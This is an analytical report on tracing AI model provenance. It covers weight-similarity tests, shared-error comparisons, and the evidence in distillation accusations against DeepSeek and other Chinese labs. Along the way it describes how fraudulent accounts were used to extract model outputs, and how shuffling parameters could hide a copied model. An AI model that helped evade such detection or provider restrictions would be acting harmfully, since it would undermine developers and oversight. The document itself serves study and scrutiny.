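The size of DeepSeek's chip fleet is still disputed, and the reported finances give some reason to think SemiAnalysis's estimate was too high, at least for DeepSeek alone. It is also unclear whether V3 was cheaper than the trend predicted. To settle that, we would need to know Sonnet's exact cost, which Anthropic hasn't published, and agree on how to compare the two models.

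Outsiders don't know what DeepSeek spent on the research behind V3. Tens of millions of dollars for development compute is a reasonable guess, but it is based on other companies' spending.

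## Identifying training methods and reused models

Developers often build a new model from an existing one. An analyst who misses this may leave the base model's pre-training out of the compute estimate. If both models are open-weight, outsiders can usually detect the reuse from the parameters. For closed models, they have to rely on indirect evidence, and much of a training recipe leaves no evidence.

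### What the files show

Most open-weight models are released in the safetensors format, in which each file begins with a list of the names, dimensions and number formats of its blocks of parameters. An analyst can download only this list, which is a few kilobytes, and work out the number of layers, the design of the attention blocks and the size of the experts. The release also includes the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and its full vocabulary.

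The number format describes how the parameters are stored. If most of them are in 8-bit form, the developer may have trained the model in 8-bit arithmetic or compressed it afterwards. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would change the peak speed to use in a hardware estimate.

Researchers can check only part of a developer's description against the model's files. The page for Upstage's *Solar Open 2 250B*, a Korean mixture-of-experts model, lists 321 experts and a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, which must match the files. It also reports about 12 trillion training tokens and 2 million GPU-hours on Nvidia B200s, but researchers can't verify those figures from the files.

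A matching architecture doesn't show that a model was reused, because developers freely copy published designs. OpenLLaMA has the dimensions of Meta's Llama, but its developers trained it independently. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) include it in their reference database to make sure that their detection tool doesn't report reuse just because the dimensions match. Developers can borrow tokenizers just as easily. For one experiment in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) trained small models from scratch with the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3 and the tokenizer of GPT-NeoX, an older model from another group.

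Developers can also name the parent model themselves. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, has an optional field for this but doesn't verify it. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier count in which more than 60% of the models on the site documented no parent.

### Testing for shared weights

A model's parameters start as random numbers. Two models that start from different random numbers end up with unrelated parameters, even if they share the same architecture and training data. But a model built on another one keeps much of the pattern in the original's parameters, often through hundreds of billions of tokens of further training.

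Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, look for this pattern in the units of the feed-forward blocks. Each unit has its own row of parameters, and the order of the rows is arbitrary. A developer could shuffle them, with matching changes elsewhere, and the model would give the same answers. In unrelated models, then, the tenth unit of one has no particular reason to resemble the tenth unit of the other. The test works as follows:

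1. Compare every unit in a layer of one model with every unit in the same layer of the other, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for rows that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones.
2. Find the one-to-one pairing of units with the highest total similarity.
3. Measure the rank correlation between this pairing and the original order, then combine the results across layers.

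For unrelated models the pairing is a random shuffle, so Zhu and colleagues can calculate an exact p-value, the probability of such a high correlation arising by chance. They tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the 7-billion-parameter Llama architecture and detected all 69 related pairs. The p-value was below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for Llama 2 and its descendant Llemma, which had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. The analyst chooses the false-positive rate, so a cutoff of 0.001 would wrongly flag one unrelated pair in a thousand. The test also did not flag two models that Zhu and colleagues trained on the same data from different random starts.

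Someone hiding a copied model could defeat this test by shuffling the units, so Zhu and colleagues built a second version. In a common type of feed-forward block, each unit calculates two numbers from separate rows of parameters, and anyone who shuffles one set of rows has to shuffle the other in the same way. The second version feeds text to both models, matches their units once using each number, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It gives no exact p-value, but it separated the 69 related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones. It still worked after the researchers retrained a feed-forward block from scratch.

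Zhang and Goldstein test the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token. They take the tokens that both models have and find the rotation that best turns one model's lists into the other's. For unrelated models the result is a random rotation. For related ones it is close to no rotation at all, apart from a possible reordering of the positions in each list. They add up the diagonal entries of the rotation after the best reordering. If this sum is T and each list has n numbers, then roughly:

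p ≈ n! × e^(−T²/2)

The factor n! accounts for all the reorderings the method could have picked. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, where n is 896, T has to exceed about 102 for the result to be meaningful.

Zhang and Goldstein used that model to test whether a new tokenizer would hide reuse. They deleted its embedding table, switched it to the GPT-NeoX tokenizer and trained it on 12 billion tokens. T was 94.5 after 1.6 billion tokens, too low to show a relationship, but about 180 after 3.3 billion, which gives a p-value of 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. Adding noise doesn't hide reuse either. Noise as strong as the embeddings left T above 99% of its maximum, while the model's score on a general-knowledge exam fell almost to the level of guessing.

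The method made no errors on LeaFBench, a public benchmark for this task, while four earlier methods were right 81% to 99.6% of the time. It also found no link between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, a very similarly designed model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Bin Adil and Aamir built their tool for quick checks. It reads 100–300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model instead of about 15 gigabytes, and combines four statistics, including the direct similarity of sampled parameters. They compared 15 models with documented parents against eight candidate base models. The tool picked the right parent in all 13 related pairs and raised no false alarms on the 107 unrelated pairs. With so few of those, the actual false-alarm rate could be almost 3%, which is high for a tool meant to scan a site with 2.9 million models.

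When a developer has merged several models by averaging their parameters, the same tool can estimate each model's share of the merge. For one merge, its estimates were within 0.011 of the published shares.

A high similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing how unrelated models score. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) examines CKA, a popular measure that compares models' internal signals on the same texts. With 200 texts and 8,192 numbers per text, unrelated signals can score 0.976 out of 1 unless the analyst corrects for the small sample. At least one published detection method uses 200 texts.

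A Korean dispute turned on a similar problem. According to KoreaTechDesk, the head of a rival company suggested that Upstage had built its Solar Open 100B on Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air. He had found a cosine similarity of 96.8% between their LayerNorm parameters, which rescale the signals passing between blocks. These parameters normally start at 1 and stay positive, so even unrelated lists of them point in similar directions. For two unrelated lists that average 1 and typically vary by 0.18, the expected similarity is:

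1 ÷ (1 + 0.18²) ≈ 0.97

*solar vs glm*, a page setting out the comparison, acknowledges that LayerNorm alone can't show whether one model was built from the other. Digital Today reports that Upstage's chief executive responded in January 2026 by showing about 70 industry and government officials the model's training logs and checkpoints, the copies saved during training. This is better evidence because a company that had started from another model would have had to fake the early checkpoints.

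Even a sound positive result doesn't show which of two models came first, or whether both descend from a third. Answering those questions requires release dates and documents.

### Comparing the wrong answers of closed models

Without the weights, an analyst can only compare the models' answers. The analyst can use Li's questions about obscure facts for this, though he wrote them to estimate model size. Shared right answers are poor evidence of a relationship, since good models get many of the same facts right. A shared mistake, such as the same wrong founding year for an obscure museum, makes a common origin more likely.

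Li takes the 400 questions in the fifth and sixth of his seven tiers of difficulty and calculates:

shared-error rate = questions with the same wrong answer ÷ questions both models got wrong

Refusals don't count as wrong answers. Li takes a rate of 0.30 or more as a sign that two models share base weights, if their correct answers also overlap heavily. He takes 0.10 to 0.30 as a sign of a common ancestor, and less than 0.10, on at least ten questions, as a sign of separate training. The median rate for models from different companies is zero.

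GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro had a rate of 0.56, so they probably share a base. But the rate was below 0.10 for each pair of consecutive versions from GPT-5 through 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.4. Li concludes that the later versions look like new training runs rather than further post-training of GPT-5, although he can't rule out that they use a heavily modified version of the same base.

That conclusion rests on only 11 to 48 questions per step that both models got wrong. With 11 questions, one matching wrong answer gives a rate of 0.09 and two give 0.18, so a single answer can change the classification. If two related models gave matching wrong answers to 20% of such questions on average, a comparison on 11 of them would class the models as separately trained about a third of the time.

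Li's other comparisons show both the promise of the method and its limits:

| Pair | Same wrong answer | Li's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 8 of 9 | Common ancestor |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 of 69 | Common ancestor |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 3 of 33 | Separate training |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash | 1 of 48 | Separate training |
| GPT-5 and Grok-4 | 8 of 21 | Unexplained |
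| GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2.6 | 7 of 22 | Unexplained |

The first row is consistent with Anthropic's description of Opus 4.1 as a post-training update. DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, which are known to be related, had a rate of 0.23. The last two rows are a problem for the method, because both rates are above the threshold for shared weights and OpenAI is very unlikely to have shared GPT-5's weights with competitors. Similar training text or training on another model's outputs could produce such matches. Li also compared about 14,000 pairs of models from different companies, so a few high rates could be due to chance.

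Other researchers compare models' outputs more generally. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that sends a suspect model many random prompts and checks whether it agrees with its supposed parent more often than unrelated models do. *TokenPrint* (2026) fingerprints models from their outputs. Its similarity scores followed the documented relationships among 32 models, but the paper cautions that outputs can't reliably establish exact provenance.

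### Clues about the training data

Developers usually build a tokenizer by running a program over a sample of text. The program starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighboring pair into a new token, so the vocabulary reflects what was common in the sample. If the vocabulary has many long Korean words, or many tokens for the runs of spaces that indent code, the sample contained a lot of Korean or code. But the sample may differ from the pre-training data, and a borrowed tokenizer reflects only the text its original maker used.

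Memorized passages are more direct evidence, because a model that continues a long, rare passage word for word almost certainly trained on a copy of it. Rare material can also reveal that a model was copied. In 2024, investigators asked Llama3-V about ancient Chinese oracle-bone inscriptions that very few models could have learned to read. The answers helped show that its makers had copied MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from another group.

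What a model recalls can also help date its training data. Li asked models about Hackergame, a yearly Chinese hacking contest. In May 2024, GPT-4o recalled that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenges from the 2023 contest, so its training data must have included text about that year's event.

It is much harder to show that something was missing from the training data. Li tested whether 140 models recognized 345 computer scientists and compared the results with the researchers' publication records. Citation counts and h-index explained only about 35% of the variation in which researchers the models recognized. On average, the models recognized even researchers with more than 10,000 citations only 59% of the time.

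The number of English Wikipedia page views a subject received was a better predictor of recall, with a correlation of 0.77 across 78 questions about places and institutions. Models also recalled the names of prominent entities more often than their founding or opening years (73% against 47%), probably because texts repeat the names far more often. A model can therefore fail to recall facts from a page it was trained on.

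### Cursor's Composer 2

Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, launched a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without naming the model it was built on. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), users spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company, which confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Composer 2 is a closed model, so outsiders couldn't have run any of the weight tests.

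Dataconomy reproduces the companies' statements. Moonshot's Kimi account said Cursor's use of the model was part of an authorized commercial partnership. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger said that not mentioning the base model was "a miss", and Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base.

By that figure, Cursor's own training used three times as much compute as the base model's. An analyst who assumed Composer 2 was a lightly tuned Kimi, and used Kimi's training compute as the estimate, would have been too low by a factor of four. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) gives the base model's share as a quarter of the pretraining, rather than a quarter of all training compute. The two differ because Cursor's training also included a great deal of reinforcement learning.

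Cursor built Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, on the same Kimi checkpoint. handyai (2026) reports in *Model Drop* that 85% of the model's total compute went to Cursor's own training. If both figures count the base the same way, the total rose from 4 to 6.7 times the base's compute.

### Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on June 30, 2025. Within days, a group called HonestAGI accused the company of building it on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) set out the group's evidence in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. They suspected upcycling, in which a developer turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, typically by copying its feed-forward blocks, and then continues training.

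For each layer, Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the parameters in each of the four attention matrices. This gives each model four curves across its layers, and the similarity score is the average correlation between two models' curves. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.927, while most other pairs among the 12 models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. As a check, they tested a model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from one of its own models, and its curves still closely resembled its parent's.

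Huawei's research lab denied the accusation, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab said it had trained Pangu from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips (The Decoder) and acknowledged only that it had used open-source code (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub. Commenters objected that standard deviations are too crude to prove copying (zhangxinyue, 2025).

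The objection has some merit. Each curve has only a few dozen points, and even within one developer's family, Qwen, scores ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) later tested the same statistic on pairs of models with known relationships. Pairs built on a shared base all scored high, but the statistic couldn't cleanly separate unrelated models from different-sized models in one series.

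On the other hand, the statistic was right 99.6% of the time on LeaFBench, so a score of 0.927 is good reason for suspicion. But we can't tell from one outlier among 12 models how often independent developers would produce such a match.

Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu among models of unclear origin. A test like theirs is better suited to checking whether Huawei started from Qwen2.5-14B, because it gives a p-value and works even when the tokenizers differ, as Pangu's and Qwen's do. Early checkpoints from Huawei would be even stronger evidence. If Huawei did start from Qwen2.5-14B, the compute estimate has to include that model's pre-training as well as the 13 trillion tokens that Huawei reported for Pangu.

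### What leaves little or no trace

Chen and colleagues found that the weights of models built on the same base differ measurably depending on the post-training method and the amount of data used. To infer how a model was post-trained from these differences, an analyst would need comparison models whose post-training is known.

Discarded experiments leave no trace in the released model, because its parameters come only from the run the developer kept. Outsiders know about the restarts in DeepSeek-V4's training only because the company described them.

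Data filtering is almost as hard to detect. A model may fail to answer questions about a dangerous subject because its developer removed the relevant documents, because few documents covered the subject, or because post-training taught the model to refuse. Outsiders also can't determine the exact training schedule, such as the order of the data and the size of each adjustment, because many schedules could have led to similar final parameters. The exception is when developers release checkpoints from throughout training.

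Weight tests also miss distillation through a model's answers, because the new model copies behavior without inheriting parameters. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) tested a method on small networks and on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The method perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and compressed descendants from other models, but grouped distilled models with independent ones. Evidence of distillation has to come from a model's answers or from records of how its developer obtained the training text.

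## Judging whether a model was trained on a rival's outputs

American companies have repeatedly accused DeepSeek and its Chinese competitors of distilling their models, and US agencies have used such accusations to dispute how much DeepSeek-V3 cost. An analyst judging such an accusation needs to know how the rival's text got into the training data, how much of it there was and which model it went into. Outsiders can rarely establish all of this.

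### How a rival's answers get into training data

A technical report that mentions distillation is not an admission of copying a competitor, because distillation is common and often uncontroversial. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that leading developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. According to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), Nvidia published a letter in July 2026, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, asking policymakers not to confuse legitimate model development with unauthorized data collection. Less than three weeks later, Meta released a model, Muse Glimmer, and highlighted its use of distillation.

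The term "distillation" also covers more than training on copied answers. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, which carries a Reuters report, describes it as having an established model evaluate a newer model's answers. In that case, the developer trains on its own model's text and takes only the grades from the rival.

Rival text can reach a training set by several routes:

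| Route | Does the developer know? | What the rival's account records show |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the rival to collect training data | Yes | The developer's queries, if the rival can tell who sent them |
| Buying conversations that other people had with the rival's model | Yes | Only the original users |
| Using a published collection of the rival's answers | Usually | Only whoever made the collection |
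| Crawling web pages that contain AI answers | Not always | Nothing useful |

Only the first two are deliberate distillation in the accusers' sense. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers bought conversations harder to stop than direct querying. The last route is almost unavoidable for anyone who trains on recent web text, because people have been posting chatbot answers online since late 2022.

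All four routes can make a new model resemble the rival, so testing the model alone can't show that its developer meant to copy anything. The kind of resemblance may give a little evidence of intent. Web pages mostly contain short answers to common questions, while a developer collecting data on purpose will ask for what it lacks, such as long worked solutions or the steps of a coding task. Resemblance in those areas is more suspicious than frequent use of the same phrases.

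### Evidence from the model's answers

Models sometimes identify themselves by a competitor's name. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu call this "very weak evidence" that Z.ai distilled from a leading company, because GLM-5 could have picked up the name from AI-generated text on the web. Soon after DeepSeek-V3's release, users noticed that it often identified itself as ChatGPT.

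If a model calls itself Claude, an analyst should become only slightly more confident that it was distilled from Claude. Suppose 60% of models distilled from Claude would call themselves Claude, and so would 30% of models trained only on recent web text. An analyst who began at even odds would move to two to one in favor of distillation. These percentages are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones. A model that gives its own name correctly may still have been trained on a rival's outputs, since a developer can use a simple text search to find and delete training examples that mention the rival.

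Shared mistakes are better evidence, but they can also have other causes. The unexplained match that Li found between Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5 Pro fits the US agencies' accusation that Moonshot distilled GPT-5 Pro. But shared web text or chance could also have produced it, and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4 matched even more closely.

*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for distillation itself. It assumes that the investigator has the suspect model's weights but can only query the supposed teacher. The test uses those weights to construct inputs, since the original training data isn't available, and then scores how closely the two models' outputs agree. It improved detection accuracy over the best earlier methods by 59.6% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, by 71.2% on the larger ImageNet and by 20% for text-to-image models. None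 of these results comes from a language model, so we can't assume that the test would work on DeepSeek-V3.

Pingzhi Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Leave It to the Experts* that a student language model picks up some of its teacher's internal patterns, in particular which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses for which kinds of text and which it tends to use together. Comparing those patterns directly requires the weights of both models. For closed models, they train a small mixture-of-experts model to imitate each one's answers and compare the two imitations, which requires only queries. They report more than 94% accuracy across their tests, and the method still worked when they used prompts to disguise the student's identity or style.

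That accuracy is high enough to guide an investigation but not to settle an accusation. If the method wrongly flagged 6% of unrelated pairs, an analyst who compared one innocent model with ten possible teachers would have a 46% chance of at least one false match. The researchers also knew which of their test models had been distilled. A commercial developer mixes any rival text with far more data from elsewhere, which probably makes the habits fainter. A positive result would not show whether the developer queried the rival, bought the data or crawled it.

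### Account records

The company that runs the rival model has much better evidence than outsiders do. It can see which accounts asked what and when, how they paid and where they connected from. Anthropic says it traced campaigns to collect its models' outputs back to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax with high confidence, by combining network addresses, details attached to each request and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, it says, other companies had seen the same people behaving the same way on their own services.

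Anthropic's evidence differs somewhat by company. The accounts it attributes to DeepSeek sent requests in a synchronized pattern and shared payment methods, and Anthropic used request details to trace them to specific researchers. For Moonshot, the request details matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and compared the campaign's timing with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to new models, so the switch is weak evidence on its own.

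The content of the requests matters too. A single prompt asking for careful data analysis looks like normal work, but Anthropic treats such prompts as distillation when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill that would be valuable in training.

Outsiders can't check any of this, because Anthropic published totals and descriptions but no logs, no token counts and no dates for DeepSeek's requests. The accused companies also haven't had an obvious chance to contest the records in court. A Chinese intellectual-property specialist told Caixin Global that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

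Account records also can't show what the developer did with the answers it collected. The developer may have trained a released model on them, used them in an abandoned experiment or thrown most of them away. Some of the traffic may not have been for training data. US agencies say that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and analyze MiniMax's own software. That may breach Anthropic's terms and speed up MiniMax's research, but it doesn't train a model on Claude's answers.

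### The record on DeepSeek-V3 and R1

Suspicions that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs first arose around the release of V3. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed were connected to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that it had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI began raising concerns privately shortly after R1 appeared, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI published the underlying records.

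DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, in material published with the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in Nature. It said it had pre-trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and had not deliberately added text generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that some of the pages contained many answers from those models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly. In its replies to the reviewers, it denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI.

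These statements are specific, but they give little detail about the ordinary fine-tuning examples in V3's post-training, which DeepSeek attributed in its original report to two of its own models, an early R1 and V2.5. The reviewers could question DeepSeek's account but, as far as the published exchange shows, could not inspect the training data.

A developer's statement that it used external data does not show that the data came from a competitor, but critics have sometimes read DeepSeek's paper as admitting that it did. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, described R1 as the product of the first highly publicized distillation attack. He added that DeepSeek's own paper described using external data to improve R1.

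The NSA, CISA and FBI made the strongest official claim about V3 on September 8, 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They say that DeepSeek has run organized campaigns since at least late 2024 to generate training data for R1 and V3, and they call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of that data.

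The agencies' list of teachers doesn't fit the original models. It has twelve entries, and at least eight of them came out after both V3 and R1:

| Named as a teacher for R1 and V3 | Released before V3 (December 2024)? |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano" | Unclear which models these are |
| Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | No |
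| GPT-5, Grok 4 | No |

The agencies place this activity between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. Most likely, "R1 and V3" includes the updated versions that DeepSeek released under those names during 2025, and the dates are approximate. If so, most of the list is irrelevant to the model that cost $5.576 million. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have been teachers for the original V3, which would be consistent with what Microsoft reportedly saw, but the agencies don't say how much text DeepSeek took from either.

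The advisory may not be independent of the companies' accusations, since Caixin Global reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed hard for the investigation. The agencies may have intelligence of their own, but unless an analyst knows they do, their findings and the companies' shouldn't count as separate confirmations. Some of the advisory's entries also need explaining, such as gpt-oss-20b, which is on its list of models that Moonshot distilled even though OpenAI released it for anyone to download and use.

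### Allegations about later models

Most of the detailed accusations concern models released after V3. On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House committee on competition with China. According to the Taipei Times, it warned that DeepSeek was extracting results from American models to train the next generation of R1. OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees getting around its restrictions, and code written to "obtain outputs for distillation in programmatic ways", as quoted by Just Security. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, adds that OpenAI said the copying had continued over the past year, while DeepSeek was reportedly preparing a major new model. DeepSeek released V4 two months after the memo.

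Anthropic followed on February 23, saying that three companies had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000, less than 1% of the total. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* was published. In the same month, Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

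More accusations soon followed. In an April 23 memo, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In June Anthropic told senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts to run nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity up to August, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives the report's figures for five of the seven Chinese labs Anthropic accused. On September 30 OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

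The table lists Anthropic's published counts, which are in exchanges. The last column converts them to tokens, assuming 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per answer.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Possible output, billions of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Not stated, before February 2026 | Over 150,000 | 0.15–1.5 |
| Moonshot | Not stated, before February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 3.4–34 |
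| MiniMax | Not stated, before February 2026 | Over 13 million | 13–130 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | 0.4–4 |
| Alibaba | April to June 2026 | Nearly 29 million | 29–290 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | 151–1,510 |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 23–230 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 3.4–34 |
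| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | 12–121 |

The rows cover different lengths of time, so they can't be used to rank the companies. The two Alibaba rows also overlap. Even if all 29 million exchanges in the earlier count took place in May and June, Anthropic must have found another 122 million, either because traffic surged after its letter or because it later linked more accounts to Alibaba. Such counts are minimums because they include only the exchanges the provider has managed to attribute.

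China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation to learn from one another's models, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. The same newspaper covered the accusation against Alibaba in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), but the company had not answered its questions. A former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime told the newspaper that the claims were an attempt to "kick away the ladder". That is a fair point to raise about motive, since Anthropic competes with these companies and uses the campaigns to argue for tighter chip controls. But neither the ministry nor the former research head gives another explanation for the traffic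 that Anthropic describes.

### DeepSeek's volume compared with V3's training data

The only published count that could concern V3's era is the 150,000 exchanges from February 2026, and even that is doubtful because Anthropic didn't date them. Suppose all of them had gone into V3. At 1,000 tokens each they would make 150 million tokens, and at 10,000 tokens each 1.5 billion. V3's pre-training used 14.8 trillion:

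150 million ÷ 14.8 trillion ≈ 0.001%

1.5 billion ÷ 14.8 trillion ≈ 0.01%

The agencies' less precise description leads to the same conclusion. They say six Chinese companies together extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which suggests around 1,000 tokens per exchange. Even if DeepSeek alone had taken ten billion tokens, that would have been only 0.07% of V3's pre-training data.

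Accidental exposure could easily have been larger. If 1% of V3's pre-training text were AI answers that DeepSeek had crawled from the web, that would be 148 billion tokens, 100 to 1,000 times the amount in the February exchanges. The 1% is only an illustration, since DeepSeek said "many" and gave no number. But an outsider who finds traces of ChatGPT in V3 can't take them as a sign of a secret campaign, because they could have come from crawled web pages.

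Small volumes matter more in post-training, where developers use far less data and choose it carefully. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on about 1.5 million examples, so 150,000 exchanges could have supplied a tenth of them. A model can also learn a lot from a modest set of examples. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from R1. That model then solved 72.6% of the problems on a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 47% for a version that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning instead.

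The type of exchange also matters. According to Anthropic, some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces the kind of worked solution that the Qwen model learned so much from. Others had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A grade may be only a few tokens long, but in reinforcement learning it determines which of the model's own attempts training will strengthen, so counting tokens understates its influence. A third group had Claude suggest inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions. Training on those could change how a model handles such topics but would not improve its mathematics.

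The volumes are larger for later models. Anthropic attributes 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks of July 2026, about 80 times the February figure. They came after the release of V4, so they could only have helped an update or a successor. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges might have yielded up to 1.5 trillion tokens, about 4% of the 36 trillion it trained Qwen3 on. A developer could use that much text in pre-training as well as fine-tuning.

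### Whether distillation explains the low cost

DeepSeek's V3 scored better than Llama 3 70B on about half the compute, and Epoch AI suspects that better data was part of the reason. Some of that data could have been answers from GPT-4o. That could explain how DeepSeek got good results from a cheap run, since OpenAI had already paid to discover what a good answer looks like. Anthropic claims more generally that distillation lets a company acquire abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them. The NSA, CISA and FBI go further and call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, not a supplement to it.

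The cost figures don't support the strong version of this argument. Pre-training made up 96% of V3's $5.576 million training cost. The cost of pre-training depends on the number of active parameters, the number of tokens and the assumed rental price of a chip. Using copied answers in post-training would not have changed any of these, and buying the answers would have added little. At Anthropic's price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $15 per million output tokens, 1.5 billion tokens would have cost $22,500. Training V3 on them once would have taken about 270 GPU-hours, or $540.

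Skipping reinforcement learning wouldn't have saved much compute either. DeepSeek reported spending $202,000 on R1-Zero, less than 4% of V3's training cost. R1-Zero also weakens the claim that DeepSeek needed a teacher model for reasoning, because it learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of o1, the model that R1 matched, so DeepSeek couldn't simply have collected it from o1's answers. DeepSeek could have used other models' worked solutions, but its published method didn't need them.

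Distillation could have saved far more on research, which the $5.576 million figure excludes. A developer with access to a strong rival can compare its own model with it, grade answers without hiring experts and see which skills are worth pursuing. If V3's development compute cost $25–58 million, as other companies' spending shares would suggest, experiments accounted for roughly $20–50 million of that. If DeepSeek would have needed twice as many experiments without a rival to learn from, it saved another $20–50 million, several times the cost of the final run. Nobody outside the company knows whether the true saving was close to that.

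The agencies' criticism of the $5.6 million figure therefore confuses two costs. DeepSeek probably spent a trivial amount collecting answers. OpenAI or Anthropic had spent an enormous amount developing the models that produced those answers, but that wasn't DeepSeek's expense.

Spending data from other companies hasn't established how much research a developer can avoid by distilling a rival's model. Denain and Wu consider MiniMax's relatively high share of spending on final training runs consistent with its distillation campaign against Claude. But their spending data for MiniMax ends in September 2025, and the agencies date the distillation to late 2025, so the campaign can't explain that spending unless it started earlier than the agencies say.

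ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is a rough comparison for DeepSeek. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred its researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result. If that is accurate, the people running a large laboratory thought distillation was quite valuable. But ByteDance's progress also depends on its staff, data and chip supply, so comparing it with DeepSeek can't show how much the ban slowed the company.

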